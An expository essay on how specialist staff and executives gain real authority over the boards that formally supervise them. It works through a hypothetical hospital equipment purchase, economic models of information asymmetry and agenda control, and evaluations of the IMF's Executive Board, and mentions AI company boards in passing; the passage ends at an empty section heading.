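# How specialist staff come to dominate the boards that supervise them, and whether this happens at AI companies

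## Boards, specialist staff and who really decides

A supervising board has the legal right to approve, reject or reverse an organisation's main decisions. Companies have boards of directors; universities, charities and many hospitals have trustees or governors. The members usually serve part-time, and some or all come from outside the organisation. The executives, who are the chief executive and the senior managers, report to the board. The specialist staff work under the executives. They are employees whose influence comes from technical knowledge rather than rank, such as a hospital's physicists or a central bank's economists.

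In technically complex organisations, the staff often choose the questions, write the papers and recommend the answers, and the board approves. Scholars of government and business have argued for about a century over how much such a board still decides. The question now also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), where safety staff test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and advise on safeguards, while a board holds formal power over the main decisions.

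### The board's powers and the board's time

Boards have large formal powers. According to Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *The Board of Directors*, the board of a public corporation sets policy and direction, appoints the officers who act for the company, and acts on other major matters. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Fama and Jensen found that boards of very different kinds can all hire, fire and pay the top managers, and that they all ratify and monitor important decisions.

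Board membership varies by type of organization. Company boards usually include some of the firm's own managers alongside outsiders, and Fama and Jensen expect the managers to have more influence because they know the business. Nonprofit boards have few or no employees as voting members and consist mostly of large donors who serve without pay. University trustees are also mainly donors, not experts in teaching or research. Outside majorities became more common on American corporate boards. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a legal text, puts the share of corporations with one at about 63 percent in 1960 and 86 percent in 1989. Outsiders can say no to the chief executive more freely than subordinates can, but they start out knowing less about the firm.

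Boards commonly meet every one to three months, and most members have other work. Many charity board members spend just a few hours a month on the job and know nobody on the staff below senior management, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Do Nonprofit Board or Staff Members Know Best?*, which offers this as a general impression and cites no survey. Alces (2014) argues that among those who monitor a company's management, including shareholders and unions, directors often pay the least regular attention, although they carry the final responsibility.

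Board members get most of their information about a decision from papers sent to them some days before the meeting. Fama and Jensen describe the sources behind such papers. University trustees rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by academics elsewhere. Company directors hear from each top manager about that manager's own projects and those of colleagues, and an audit committee brings in external auditors. Apart from the outside academics and the auditors, nearly all of these sources work for the organisation the board supervises.

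### Four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen divide any organisational decision into four steps:

- *Initiation*: working out a proposal for the use of the organisation's resources.
- *Ratification*: choosing which proposals will go ahead.
- *Implementation*: carrying out the chosen ones.
- *Monitoring*: measuring how well the people responsible have done, and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiating and implementing decisions as "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They call ratifying and monitoring decisions "decision control". At the top of an organisation, staff and executives manage decisions and the board controls them.

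The split exists partly because much of the knowledge that matters to a decision in a complex organisation is detailed, hard to pass on and spread among people at every level. It is easier to let those people make the proposals than to move everything they know up to the board. But they do not bear most of the financial consequences, so if they also approved and judged their own proposals, little would stop them from serving their own interests. Fama and Jensen found the same division of steps in large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, and argued that such organisations survive partly because of it.

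Their argument explains who is responsible for each step, but not how much choice the second step involves. A board ratifies a plan whether it picks from four worked-out options or approves the only one presented with little scrutiny.

### A hospital buys a radiotherapy machine

A hypothetical hospital has a board of eleven. The chief executive and the medical director, who is a surgeon, are employees. The other nine are outsiders, including an accountant, a solicitor, a retired headteacher and the owner of a building firm. None of the eleven has worked in radiotherapy, which treats tumours with beams of radiation. The board meets every two months.

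In January the head of medical physics, whose team calibrates the radiation equipment, sends the chief executive a two-page memo. One of the hospital's two radiotherapy machines is twelve years old and lost nineteen treatment days last year to breakdowns. The chief executive asks for a proposal. Through the spring the physicists and two cancer doctors look at five possibilities:

- overhaul the old machine;
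- lease a new one;
- send some patients to another hospital forty minutes away;
- buy a standard replacement for $4 million;
- buy an advanced model for $7 million, which follows the tumour as the patient breathes.

They drop the first three. In June the finance department checks the sums, and the chief executive cuts the draft from thirty pages to twelve and puts it on the July agenda. The paper compares the two purchases and recommends the advanced one.

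Board members receive the paper six days before the meeting, in a 240-page pack. The board spends twenty-five minutes on it. The head of medical physics presents it. The accountant asks about the maintenance contract, the headteacher asks where patients will go during installation, and both get good answers. Nobody asks about the hospital forty minutes away, because the paper does not mention it. If the board votes no, the old machine stays in use and goes on breaking down. The board approves the proposal by eleven votes to nil.

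Initiation took six months, and ratification took twenty-five minutes. The physicists then handle implementation, installing the machine and training the operators. A year later, the board does its monitoring by reading the physics department's own report on treatment days and patient numbers.

### Officials, managers and Mace's directors

Long before anyone modelled it, observers noticed that those with the right to decide may not be the ones who actually decide. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, wrote that a political "master" faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this held whether the master was a voting public, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. His example of an absolute ruler is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who ratified angry decrees abolishing serfdom. They came to nothing because the officials responsible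 for implementing them ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas. Weber added that officials widen their advantage by keeping what they know secret. But he cautioned that an organisation's dependence on its experts does not show that they rule it, since slave economies depended on slaves who did not rule.

For companies, the classic text is Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit it with the first empirical evidence that the owners of large corporations no longer controlled them. Berle and Means worried most about managers enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, and they looked to the law for a remedy. Later theorists focused on milder faults, such as managers' taste for perks, and on private remedies, such as financial incentives. None of this fits the hospital's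 physicists very well. They make no money from the purchase, and if they favour the more expensive machine, it may be because they would enjoy working with it.

Myles Mace then interviewed directors about what they did, which led to his book *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). Its main finding, according to Henke's *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning* (1986), was that the typical board took no part in setting objectives, strategies or policies. Mace wrote in the subtitle of an article, *The president and the board of directors* (reprinted 2009), that the accepted roles of boards have "little relationship" to what boards do in practice.

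Mace's finding is limited in two ways. He studied boards and company presidents, so a passive board in his account is evidence of executives' influence and tells us little about specialists lower in the company. Interviews can also mislead. Over a decade later, Henke studied the boards of more than 225 American firms. Most chairmen said that their boards took no part in strategic planning, but Henke found that in practice the boards did.

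Not all boards are so remote from the staff. Klarner, Probst and Useem (2019), in *Opening the black box*, interviewed 21 directors and executives at four of the largest drug companies. Directors with scientific expertise dealt directly with employees involved in research, then took what they had learned to the full board. Expertise did not guarantee this, since boards with a similar mix of skills differed in how involved they got.

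### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave Weber's point about knowledge the terms now in general use. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their first example is a board and its management.

Someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole argue that she will approve the subordinate's proposal if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly similar things, because her own choice might well turn out worse. The hospital's accountant may think $7 million is a lot of money, but he cannot tell whether the cheaper machine would harm patients, so a vote for it would be a guess. The board keeps its formal authority at the July meeting, but the people who prepared the paper have real authority over the choice.

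Lack of time has the same effect as lack of training. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior who oversees too many matters learns little about each and ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best for her. They remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

Control can also be lost at more than one level. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. When a board approves a proposal, real authority may therefore lie with the chief executive or with people in the divisions, and the vote doesn't show which.

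### When reliance becomes staff dominance

An uninformed board that approves its staff's proposal may be doing the most sensible thing open to it. A charge of staff dominance therefore has to claim more than that staff have real authority. Three conditions must hold together:

1. Staff set the options that the board considers.
2. The board almost always approves.
3. The outcome follows the staff's preference where an informed board would have chosen differently.

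Anyone with access to the agendas and minutes can check the first two. The third is a counterfactual, which makes it the source of most of the difficulty in this subject. An "informed" board here means the same members with the same aims, plus the relevant knowledge that the staff have. A board of physicists would not meet this definition, because its members might share the staff's preferences as well as their knowledge.

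Suppose the hospital treats many lung cancers. Lung tumours move with every breath, so a machine that follows them spares healthy tissue in a large share of the patients. Board members who understood this would still have voted for the $7 million machine. Now suppose that few of the patients have tumours that move much, and that the physicists mainly want a machine that helps them publish research and attract recruits. Had the members known that, they would have bought the standard model and spent the other $3 million on the wards. In both cases, the board could receive the same accurate paper, ask the same questions and vote the same way. The third condition is met only in the second case, and if the board's other decisions go the same way, the hospital has staff dominance.

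Ordinary delegation can resemble dominance by staff. In small theatre or music companies, Fama and Jensen note, an artistic director usually chooses the performers and initiates and carries out major decisions, while a board chooses, monitors and evaluates the director. The board has chosen who decides and can judge the results. In government, *Strategic Subdelegation*, by Feinstein and Nou, examines formal records of politically appointed heads of American agencies delegating powers to civil servants they cannot easily dismiss. The appointees delegated more readily when the civil servants' views were close to their own, as one would expect of leaders who want the decisions they would have made themselves. They were especially willing to delegate in the last months before another party's appointees took over, and the new appointees may well see the arrangement differently.

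Executive dominance has the same three conditions, with executives in the place of specialists. Weber describes a constitutional monarchy in which every matter goes through the prime minister before reaching the king, which leaves the king largely under the tutelage of his own chief official. At the hospital, the physicists might have recommended the standard machine, and the chief executive, wanting something impressive to show donors, might have reversed the recommendation while cutting the draft to twelve pages. The board would have no way of knowing. Fama and Jensen thought that executives dominate boards less often than it appears. In their view, a chief executive who seems all-powerful has more often learned to work with the board's controls than to suppress them, and boards do remove such people.

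In capture by outsiders, the preference that wins belongs to someone who does not work for the organisation. For instance, the manufacturer of the advanced machine might have helped the physicists write the specification so that only its own model qualified. Weber described conditions in economic regulation that could lead to this kind of capture. He thought private businesses were the only group that knew more about their own field than officials did, because a business suffers for its own errors and an official does not. As a result, measures aimed at business often failed to work as the authorities intended. Weber was describing firms that frustrate a regulator rather than steer one, but the advantage in knowledge that lets them do the first would also help them do the second.

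## How unequal knowledge moves decisions to the staff

Weber traced officials' power to secrecy as well as expertise. Some secrecy has a practical use, as in diplomacy or military planning, but Weber thought officials kept much more secret than this required because it protected their power. He described them as resisting a parliament's attempts to learn from its own experts and as content with a parliament that knew little.

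An information asymmetry is economists' term for a lasting difference in what two parties know about a decision. Expertise and secrecy both produce one, but secrets are much easier to share than expertise. A hospital physicist can answer questions openly for an hour and still know far more about radiation than the accountant on the board. Later economists modeled two things Weber had not worked out, which were how much say a board loses by knowing less and why staff who share most of its aims would hide things from it.

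### Who learns the facts

Aghion and Tirole imagine a superior and a subordinate, here a board and its specialist staff, choosing among at least three projects. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly is not worth the risk. The board and the staff investigate separately, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The board learns everything with probability E, and the staff with probability e.

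A decision can then go three ways:

- The board has learned the facts. It picks its own favourite, whatever the staff recommend. This happens with probability E.
- The board has learned nothing, but the staff know the facts. They recommend their own favourite and the board approves it, because on average it beats doing nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e.
- Nobody has learned anything, and no project goes ahead. This happens with probability (1 − E) × (1 − e).

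If a busy board has E = 0.1 and a diligent staff has e = 0.8, the board's choice prevails in 10% of cases and the staff's in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The remaining 18% lead to no action. The staff therefore decide about seven times as often as the board, even though the board could overrule them every time.

How much this hurts the board depends on how closely its preferences match the staff's. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that the board and staff prefer the same one. If α is 0.9, then in a tenth of the 72%, or about 7% of all decisions, the staff get a project that an informed board would have turned down. If α is 0.5, this happens in 36% of decisions. Staff with the same large share of real authority could therefore be dominating their board or mostly doing what it would have wanted.

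An uninformed board also keeps some bargaining power. In an example from Aghion and Tirole, staff can prove what they know but might favour a project that would lose the board money. The board can refuse to approve anything until it sees evidence that rules out the losing project, though it still can't pick the best one.

### Why closer checking can lower staff effort

A board that dislikes these odds might try to learn more for itself, but in the model this discourages the staff. They investigate because they may get a project they like, one that teaches them something or helps their careers. Their findings decide the matter only when the board has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If the project is worth b to them, they investigate until the marginal effort of becoming more certain equals (1 − E) × b, so they stop sooner when E rises. A physicist who expects the board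 to commission its own study has less reason to spend the spring comparing machines.

Suppose e is proportional to 1 − E. If the board raises E from 0.1 to 0.5, e drops from 0.8 to 0.44.

| | Board learns the facts (E) | Staff learn the facts (e) | Board's choice prevails | Staff's choice prevails | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Close checking | 0.50 | 0.44 | 50% | 22% | 28% |

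Under close checking, the board decides far more often, but more decisions also come to nothing. With α at 0.9, the board gets its favourite project 75% of the time under light checking and 70% under close checking, so close checking leaves it worse off even before counting the directors' time. With α at 0.5, close checking raises the figure from 46% to 61%. In this example, light checking becomes better for the board when α is above about 0.8.

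Aghion and Tirole's result concerns the search for good proposals, where nobody knows the right answer at the start. They point out that checking for embezzlement or tax cheating is different, because both sides know beforehand that these are wrong, and closer inspection makes people behave better. A hospital board can check expense claims as strictly as it likes without discouraging its physicists from doing research.

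Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior does best to take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because her promise not to interfere is more credible when she has little time to do so. A crowded board agenda might therefore be part of a sensible arrangement. But the result assumes that someone chose the workload with this trade-off in mind, and agendas also fill up through neglect.

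Urgency has a similar effect. If the superior can only start investigating once a proposal arrives, and every day of delay costs money, she spends less time investigating an opportunity that will soon pass. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves the proposal without investigating it.

Having several members changes how much a board learns. When members share the benefits of a good decision equally, each does all the work of her own study but gets only a fraction of the gain, so she is tempted to leave it to the others. Under the standard assumption that effort rises quadratically with the amount learned, a bigger board knows less in total than a smaller one. A bigger board can know more if each member can learn a little easily but finds further study very hard. Members with different aims may check more carefully because they distrust one another's advice, or the staff may play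 them off against each other.

### Why staff keep things back

In the same model, staff have a motive for the secrecy that Weber described. Suppose the physicists know from the start which two of a dozen machines are worth studying. If they tell the board, its own investigation becomes easier, E goes up, and the physicists run a greater risk that the board will choose for itself.

Whether staff tell the board depends on how much they would benefit from its choice. Let β be the average share of their best possible benefit that they get when the board picks its own favourite. When telling the board makes the difference, they receive β. By staying silent, they receive the full benefit with probability e, the chance that they learn the facts themselves. So they tell the board only if β is larger than e. Staff who are better at finding things out therefore have less reason to help the board do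 so. If e is 0.8, the board's favourite would have to give staff more than 80% of the benefit that their own would.

The staff stay silent because the board has the right to overrule them. If the staff had the formal authority instead, they would gain by informing the board, since they would use the board's findings only when their own investigation had failed. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this always holds. For example, staff who could bargain over pay might want to hide from the board that both sides preferred the same project.

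### Advice from staff with a known bias

Staff often advise on an amount, such as how much to spend, and the board may know that the staff always want more. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much a biased expert can tell a decision-maker who has no way of checking.

Suppose the right amount for the hospital to spend on radiotherapy is between zero and $10 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the physicists know the right amount. The board wants to spend exactly that amount, and the physicists always want to spend $1 million more. If the $10 million range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the physicists' bias is 0.1.

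The physicists cannot credibly give an exact figure, because they would add a million if the board took their number at face value and two million if the board subtracted a million.

The board can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the physicists say either "modest need", meaning that the right amount is below $3 million, or "large need", meaning that it is above. The board responds with the midpoint of the range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. When the right amount is exactly $3 million, the physicists want $4 million, which is $2.5 million away from either sum. They prefer the smaller sum when the right amount is below $3 million and the larger sum when it is above, so they have no reason to lie.

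If the line between a small and a large need were set in the middle of the scale, the physicists would sometimes misreport the need. The board would spend $2.5 million if they claimed a small need and $7.5 million if they claimed a large one. Physicists who knew that the right amount was $4.5 million would want $5.5 million, so they would claim a large need, because $7.5 million is closer to what they want than $2.5 million is.

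Adding a third message doesn't work either. To keep the physicists honest, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here $4 million. Three ranges would need more than $12 million, but the whole scale covers only $10 million. Once the bias reaches $2.5 million, even two messages don't work, and the board can learn nothing useful from what the physicists say.

Crawford and Sobel measure the loss by the square of the board's error. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031, with two messages and 0.083 with no advice. In money, the typical error is about $1.8 million with two messages and $2.9 million with no advice. It would be $1 million if the board let the physicists choose the amount.

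The physicists do not get their way in this model. The board spends $5 million on average, which is also the average of the right amounts. It knows about the extra million and allows for it, so it sometimes overspends and sometimes underspends. The physicists lose too, and would be better off if they could bind themselves to tell the exact truth.

This is quite different from the 72% in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the staff actually get the projects they want. Here the board can choose any amount and knows how large the bias is, whereas in their model it can only accept or reject a finished proposal. A board that didn't know the physicists were padding their figures would pay the extra million.

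### What managers tell a strict board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira applied the problem to company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises the chief executive and supervises her. If she tells the directors what she knows, she gets better advice, but she also gives them the information they need to overrule her. She therefore tells a strict board less than a friendly one, so shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendly board.

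In that model the chief executive already has the information and decides whether to share it. *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) models an earlier stage, when she is deciding what to find out. She chooses how to study the question, perhaps by picking a consultant or a type of test, but she cannot falsify the result. The directors see the report and can investigate further, though this takes time and attention.

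An invented example shows how a chief executive can use knowledge her board lacks. Of every 100 projects that come up, 30 would each earn the company $1 million, 50 would each lose it $1 million, and 20 would each lose it $3 million. The board wants only the 30 profitable projects. The chief executive likes running a bigger company, so she also wants the 50 that would each lose $1 million, but not the 20 that would each lose $3 million.

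If her study recommended all 80 of the projects she likes, the board would refuse them because as a group they lose money. If it recommended the 30 good projects and 30 mildly bad ones, the group would break even, and a board that couldn't investigate would accept the recommendation. But directors who could investigate would probably want to, because half of the recommended projects are bad.

Suppose the directors accept recommendations without investigating only if at least 75% of the recommended projects are good. The chief executive then chooses a method that recommends the 30 good projects and 10 mildly bad ones. The board approves all 40 without investigating, and the company loses $10 million on the bad ones. If the directors are busier and investigate only when fewer than 60% of the recommended projects are good, 20 bad projects get through.

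Gregor and Michaeli's general results follow this pattern. The report is always just good enough to stop the board investigating, and the board approves every good project and some bad ones. The board's power to investigate still matters, though it is never used, because without it the chief executive could win approval with a vaguer report. A board less friendly to her gets a more precise report, since it would reject a vague one.

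A later paper, *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024), distinguishes routine projects, whose value directors can see for themselves, from novel ones. When a project involves a new technology or an unfamiliar market, the chief executive has much more freedom in how to study its value. She sets a cutoff, and the study shows only whether the value is above or below it.

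Suppose novel projects are worth anything from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $10 million, all equally likely, and she wants any project that loses less than $6 million, so she sets the cutoff there. Projects above it earn $2 million on average, so a board that wants to make money approves every one, although three in eight of them will lose money. To get a cutoff at zero, the shareholders would need directors so cautious that they insisted on an average gain of $5 million. But those directors would also reject a routine project worth $3 million, which the shareholders would want. The board could avoid this problem by committing in advance to demand an average gain of $5 million from novel projects only. Few boards can keep such a promise when an attractive proposal is in front of them, and the main model assumes that they can't.

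Adams and Ferreira's model and Gregor and Michaeli's thus have opposite implications for how a manager treats a strict board. Which one fits depends on where the information comes from. A strict board will hear less of a manager's private opinion if she can shade it or keep it to herself, but it will get better evidence if she has to produce that evidence by a method everyone can see. Gregor and Michaeli's 2021 paper cites research showing that corporate investment fell after regulators required more independent boards. The fall is consistent with their model, but it would also have happened if the new directors had rejected more proposals.

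All three papers describe dominance by chief executives, but their reasoning would also apply to specialist staff who design the tests that their own recommendations depend on.

### The International Monetary Fund's Executive Board

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and regularly reviews the economies of its member countries. Its Executive Board approves its loans and policies. In 2008 the Board had 24 Directors acting for 185 countries, some for a single country and others for a large group. The Managing Director both chairs the Board and heads the staff. He and three deputies made up what the IMF calls Management, which corresponds to the executives of a company.

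The IMF's Board is a hard test of the idea that boards lose control because they know less than their staff, since its Directors were far better equipped than most board members. The Board sat all year round. About 70% of the Directors came from central banks, finance ministries and treasuries, and their offices had 240 staff, over 9% of the IMF's workforce.

*Governance of the IMF* (2008) is a study by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of Management. The office ran surveys between November 2007 and February 2008 and received replies from finance ministries and central banks in 117 countries, 57% of the current and recent Board members it approached, and 44% of senior staff. It also interviewed more than 50 current and former Board members and a similar number of staff, and commissioned background papers that drew on the archives.

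In 2008, as a global financial crisis was developing, Board members and staff both rated the understanding of banks and financial markets among the Board's weakest skills, although about 90% of the member governments surveyed called it essential. Half of all Directors left within 23 months, and Board members said that a newcomer took six months to a year to become fully effective, so a typical Director might spend a quarter to a half of the job learning it. But some members observed that Directors who stay very long can start to see things as the staff and Management do.

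The IMF's Board spent a lot of time discussing the regular reviews of each country, known as Article IV consultations, but added little to them. Only 20% of Board members and 15% of senior staff thought the Board added significant value to these reviews, and 40% of the staff thought it added nothing or made them worse. In 2006, an average of four of the 24 Directors attended each discussion, and deputies and advisers filled the other seats.

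On larger questions, the evaluators found that the Board was mostly reactive. In 2006, Management designed the IMF's strategy for the coming years, and the Board reviewed and approved it. The evaluators concluded that the Board was poorly placed to supervise Management because it had approved nearly every decision Management made. About 80% of the Board members surveyed said the Board was not involved enough in judging Management's performance.

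The surveys also showed a fear of repercussions, which none of the models includes. Among Board members, 36% said they could criticise staff and Management without such fear only "rarely" or "only on some issues". The figure was 67% among Directors from low-income countries, which are the most likely to need the IMF's money. Such a Director may know that a staff paper is wrong and still say nothing.

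The Board was sometimes passive because the most powerful member governments had already agreed to what it was asked to approve. In a major financial crisis, the evaluators found, a small network of senior officials from the most closely involved governments worked out a rescue with Management and staff, often in private meetings and conference calls. Management then took the finished package to the Board for approval. Anyone who saw only the Board's vote could mistake this for control by the staff.

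Ten years later, *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018) returned to the same questions for the evaluation office. It found that Directors were receiving papers earlier, and that informal sessions, where they could give their views before a proposal was final, had grown from 15% to 35% of the Board's time. From 2014, new Directors could attend an induction course of three half-days, but few did. Directors' time in office had fallen to a median of about 21 months.

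Many Directors still complained to Kim and colleagues that Management dominated decisions by controlling the agenda, the staff's time and the flow of information, though others thought that power was balanced. In the survey, over half of the respondents from Directors' offices were dissatisfied with the Board's influence on policy and believed that Management's views generally prevailed. Only 59 people from those offices replied, 29% of those asked, and Kim and colleagues treated the surveys as a supplement to their interviews.

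Staff and Directors' offices also differed on how much the staff listened. Nine in ten of the senior staff who replied said they consulted Directors early, and three-quarters said they took in the Board's feedback at least to some extent. Half the respondents from Directors' offices said staff followed the Board's instructions adequately but often late.

Some Directors were much better informed than others. Those from large economies generally said they received enough information in good time and had no trouble challenging the staff. Directors for groups of smaller countries often got little technical help from home and could review some items only superficially. One such group had 53 IMF loan programmes between 2008 and 2017, while nine of the 24 Directors' constituencies had none. Limits on the length of country papers reduced the reading, but several Directors said the limits sometimes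 led to cursory treatment of important issues.

One would expect these differences if a board's influence comes from knowledge. But the Directors with the best information also have the most votes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of voting power. A clear majority of survey respondents thought that a Director's influence broadly matched voting power. According to Kim and colleagues, Management and staff probably shape their proposals to suit the largest shareholders, whose support they need. A Board that approves such a proposal may be indirectly following its most powerful members.

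The IMF's record therefore supports part of the theory. Unequal knowledge weakened even a board of well-qualified people with offices of their own. The advantage went mainly to Management, which directed the specialists' work and controlled what reached the Board. Neither evaluation compared the Board's decisions with the ones fully informed Directors would have made, so neither can show that Management or its staff dominated the Board in the full sense.

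The evaluators and the Directors also disagreed about what the Board should do. In 2008, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office advised the Board to step back from daily business, delegate more of it to committees and perhaps to Management, and concentrate on strategy and supervision. The Directors whom Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted a lighter workload, but they unanimously wanted the Board to keep its part in individual loans and country reviews. They argued that this was how they could see whether the staff were carrying out the strategy.

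## How control of the agenda limits what a board can choose

Some IMF Directors complained that Management controlled the agenda as well as information. Either kind of control can work without the other. If the members of the hospital board spent a year learning everything the physicists know about radiotherapy, the staff could no longer mislead them but would still decide what the board voted on. That can be enough to produce an outcome the board would never have chosen.

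Agenda control is the power to choose which questions and which options reach the board, and when. Four powers make it up, and different people can hold them:

- keeping a question off the agenda;
- choosing the options for a question that is on it;
- choosing the order in which the board votes on the options;
- choosing when the question comes up.

At the hospital, the physicists and cancer doctors narrowed the board's options from five to two, and the chief executive set the timing by putting the paper on the July agenda.

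### Questions that never reach the board

Nobody raised the idea of sending patients to the hospital forty minutes away, so the hospital board never considered it. In 1962, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz called this the "second face of power", which means keeping decisions to safe subjects so that no argument starts. They called the result a "nondecision". The first face of power is winning an open argument over a decision.

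*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of their work, objects that the term mixes up cases where someone secretly blocks a question with cases where an organisation's habits favour some questions over others without anyone planning it. The physicists may have dropped the other hospital because they were afraid of losing patients to it, or because equipment papers at their hospital have always been about buying equipment. The board would get the same paper either way, but the staff would be using power over it only in the first case.

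Nondecisions are hard to study because minutes record only what a board discussed. A complete set of minutes can still reveal some of them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, analysed a year of full minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. One of the companies had to find a new strategic partner. The chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, chose one himself, and then explained his choice to the directors in an update. The directors never voted on the choice, but two meetings later they approved the legal papers.

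Those directors at least knew what was going on, and any of them could have asked for a vote. At another company, the operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board, which kept him in his job a while longer. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, some of them told him so, and he found a job elsewhere.

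### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much someone can gain by choosing the options that others vote on. They had in mind American local government, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. They assumed the official wants the largest budget possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief that the community needs the service. The official knows what the voters want, and nothing about the proposal is hidden from them. If they vote no, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

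In the hospital example, the staff take the role of the official and the board takes the role of the voters. Spending is measured in hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the standard machine costs 40 and the advanced one 70. We assume that the staff can propose any amount and that the board now knows all about radiotherapy. The board would ideally spend 40, while the staff want to spend 100. If the board rejects the proposal, the hospital keeps the old machine and spends 10 on repairs.

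Suppose also that the board dislikes spending too little and spending too much equally. The fallback is 30 below its ideal, so it will accept any amount up to 70, which is 30 above its ideal. The staff propose 70 and the board approves it. The board is indifferent between 70 and the fallback, and Romer and Rosenthal count such ties as a yes, but cautious staff could ask for 69 to avoid the tie.

The board would have gained a lot by spending 40 instead of 10. It ends up spending 70, which gains it nothing, because 70 and 10 are both 30 away from its ideal. Further training for its members would not help, because the board was already fully informed and voted in its own interest.

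When the fallback is below 40, the most the staff can get is 80 minus the fallback.

| Fallback outcome | Staff propose | Hospital spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | nothing | 40 |
| 60 | nothing | 60 |

The worse the fallback is for the board, the more the staff can ask for. The last row is different because the staff propose nothing. Suppose the hospital has a lease that renews automatically at 60 unless the board agrees to something else. The board would reject anything higher and the staff don't want anything lower, so the hospital keeps spending 60. The board would prefer to spend 40, but it never gets to vote on that.

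Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one that every voter thinks is too expensive.

Romer and Rosenthal also drew a more speculative lesson for a bill before Congress in 1976. The bill would have required Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years, with a review that started from zero, mainly to get rid of outdated programmes. They pointed out that when Congress wants to keep a programme, the agency can use a fallback of zero as a threat. They thought a fallback above zero would hold down such budgets better. The default matters in the same way when an AI company's board considers releasing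 a model.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The staff get 70 only if they know that the board's ideal is 40. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 35 or 45. A board that wants 35 will accept up to 60, and a board that wants 45 will accept up to 80. If the staff ask for 60, they are sure to get it. If they ask for 80, they get it half the time and are left with 10 the other half, for an average of 45. They do better to ask for 60, so a little uncertainty leaves them with 10 less.

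Greater uncertainty about the board's ideal can lead the staff to ask for more, even though the uncertainty reduces what they get on average. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be 20 or 60, and a rejected proposal leaves the staff with 10. The most they can safely request is 30. Requesting 100 gets them 55 on average, so staff who care only about the average will request 100, and the board will reject half of their proposals. In the basic model the board never rejects a proposal, because the staff know what will pass.

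The figure of 70 also assumes that the board minds overspending and underspending equally. If it minds overspending twice as much, a fallback 30 below its ideal is only as bad as a proposal 15 above it, and the staff get 55. If it minds underspending twice as much, perhaps because patients would go untreated, it will accept 100, which is all the staff want. Romer and Rosenthal's general result does not require voters to mind both equally. It assumes only that each voter has an ideal amount and, on either side of it, likes amounts less the further away they are. As long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces what the staff can get.

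Allowing amendments makes much more difference. If any member can move to replace 70 with 40, the motion passes, and the board then approves 40. It would do the same with a fallback of 60. When members want different amounts, open competition between proposals leads to the amount the middle member wants, the sixth of eleven. The staff's preference then has no effect on the outcome. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran laboratory committees under simple majority rule and under a closed rule, which bans amendments. A standard theory of which outcomes a committee can settle on predicted the committees' choices fairly well under both rules.

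A right to amend is more useful for some decisions than for others. A board can cut a travel budget from 70 to 40 by changing a number, but to replace a $7 million machine with a $4 million one, somebody has to know that a cheaper model exists and whether it would treat the patients properly. The hospital's paper described both machines, so a member could easily have moved to buy the standard one. If the paper had covered only the advanced machine, the right to amend would have been of little use to anyone who hadn't done some research.

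The basic model also has only one vote, whereas staff whose proposal fails can often make another. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends the analysis to uncertain turnout and to a sequence of elections. Repeat votes can help either side. Staff who think the board's ideal is either 35 or 45 could ask for 80 first, then for 60 if the board refuses. If the board judges each proposal on its merits, the staff get 70 on average, instead of 60 with a single vote. But a board that wants 45 and expects a second proposal will reject the 80 and wait for the 60. If it believes the staff will keep lowering their request, it can wait for 45. How long it can wait depends on how much harm the broken machine does in the meantime.

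### How timing changes the fallback

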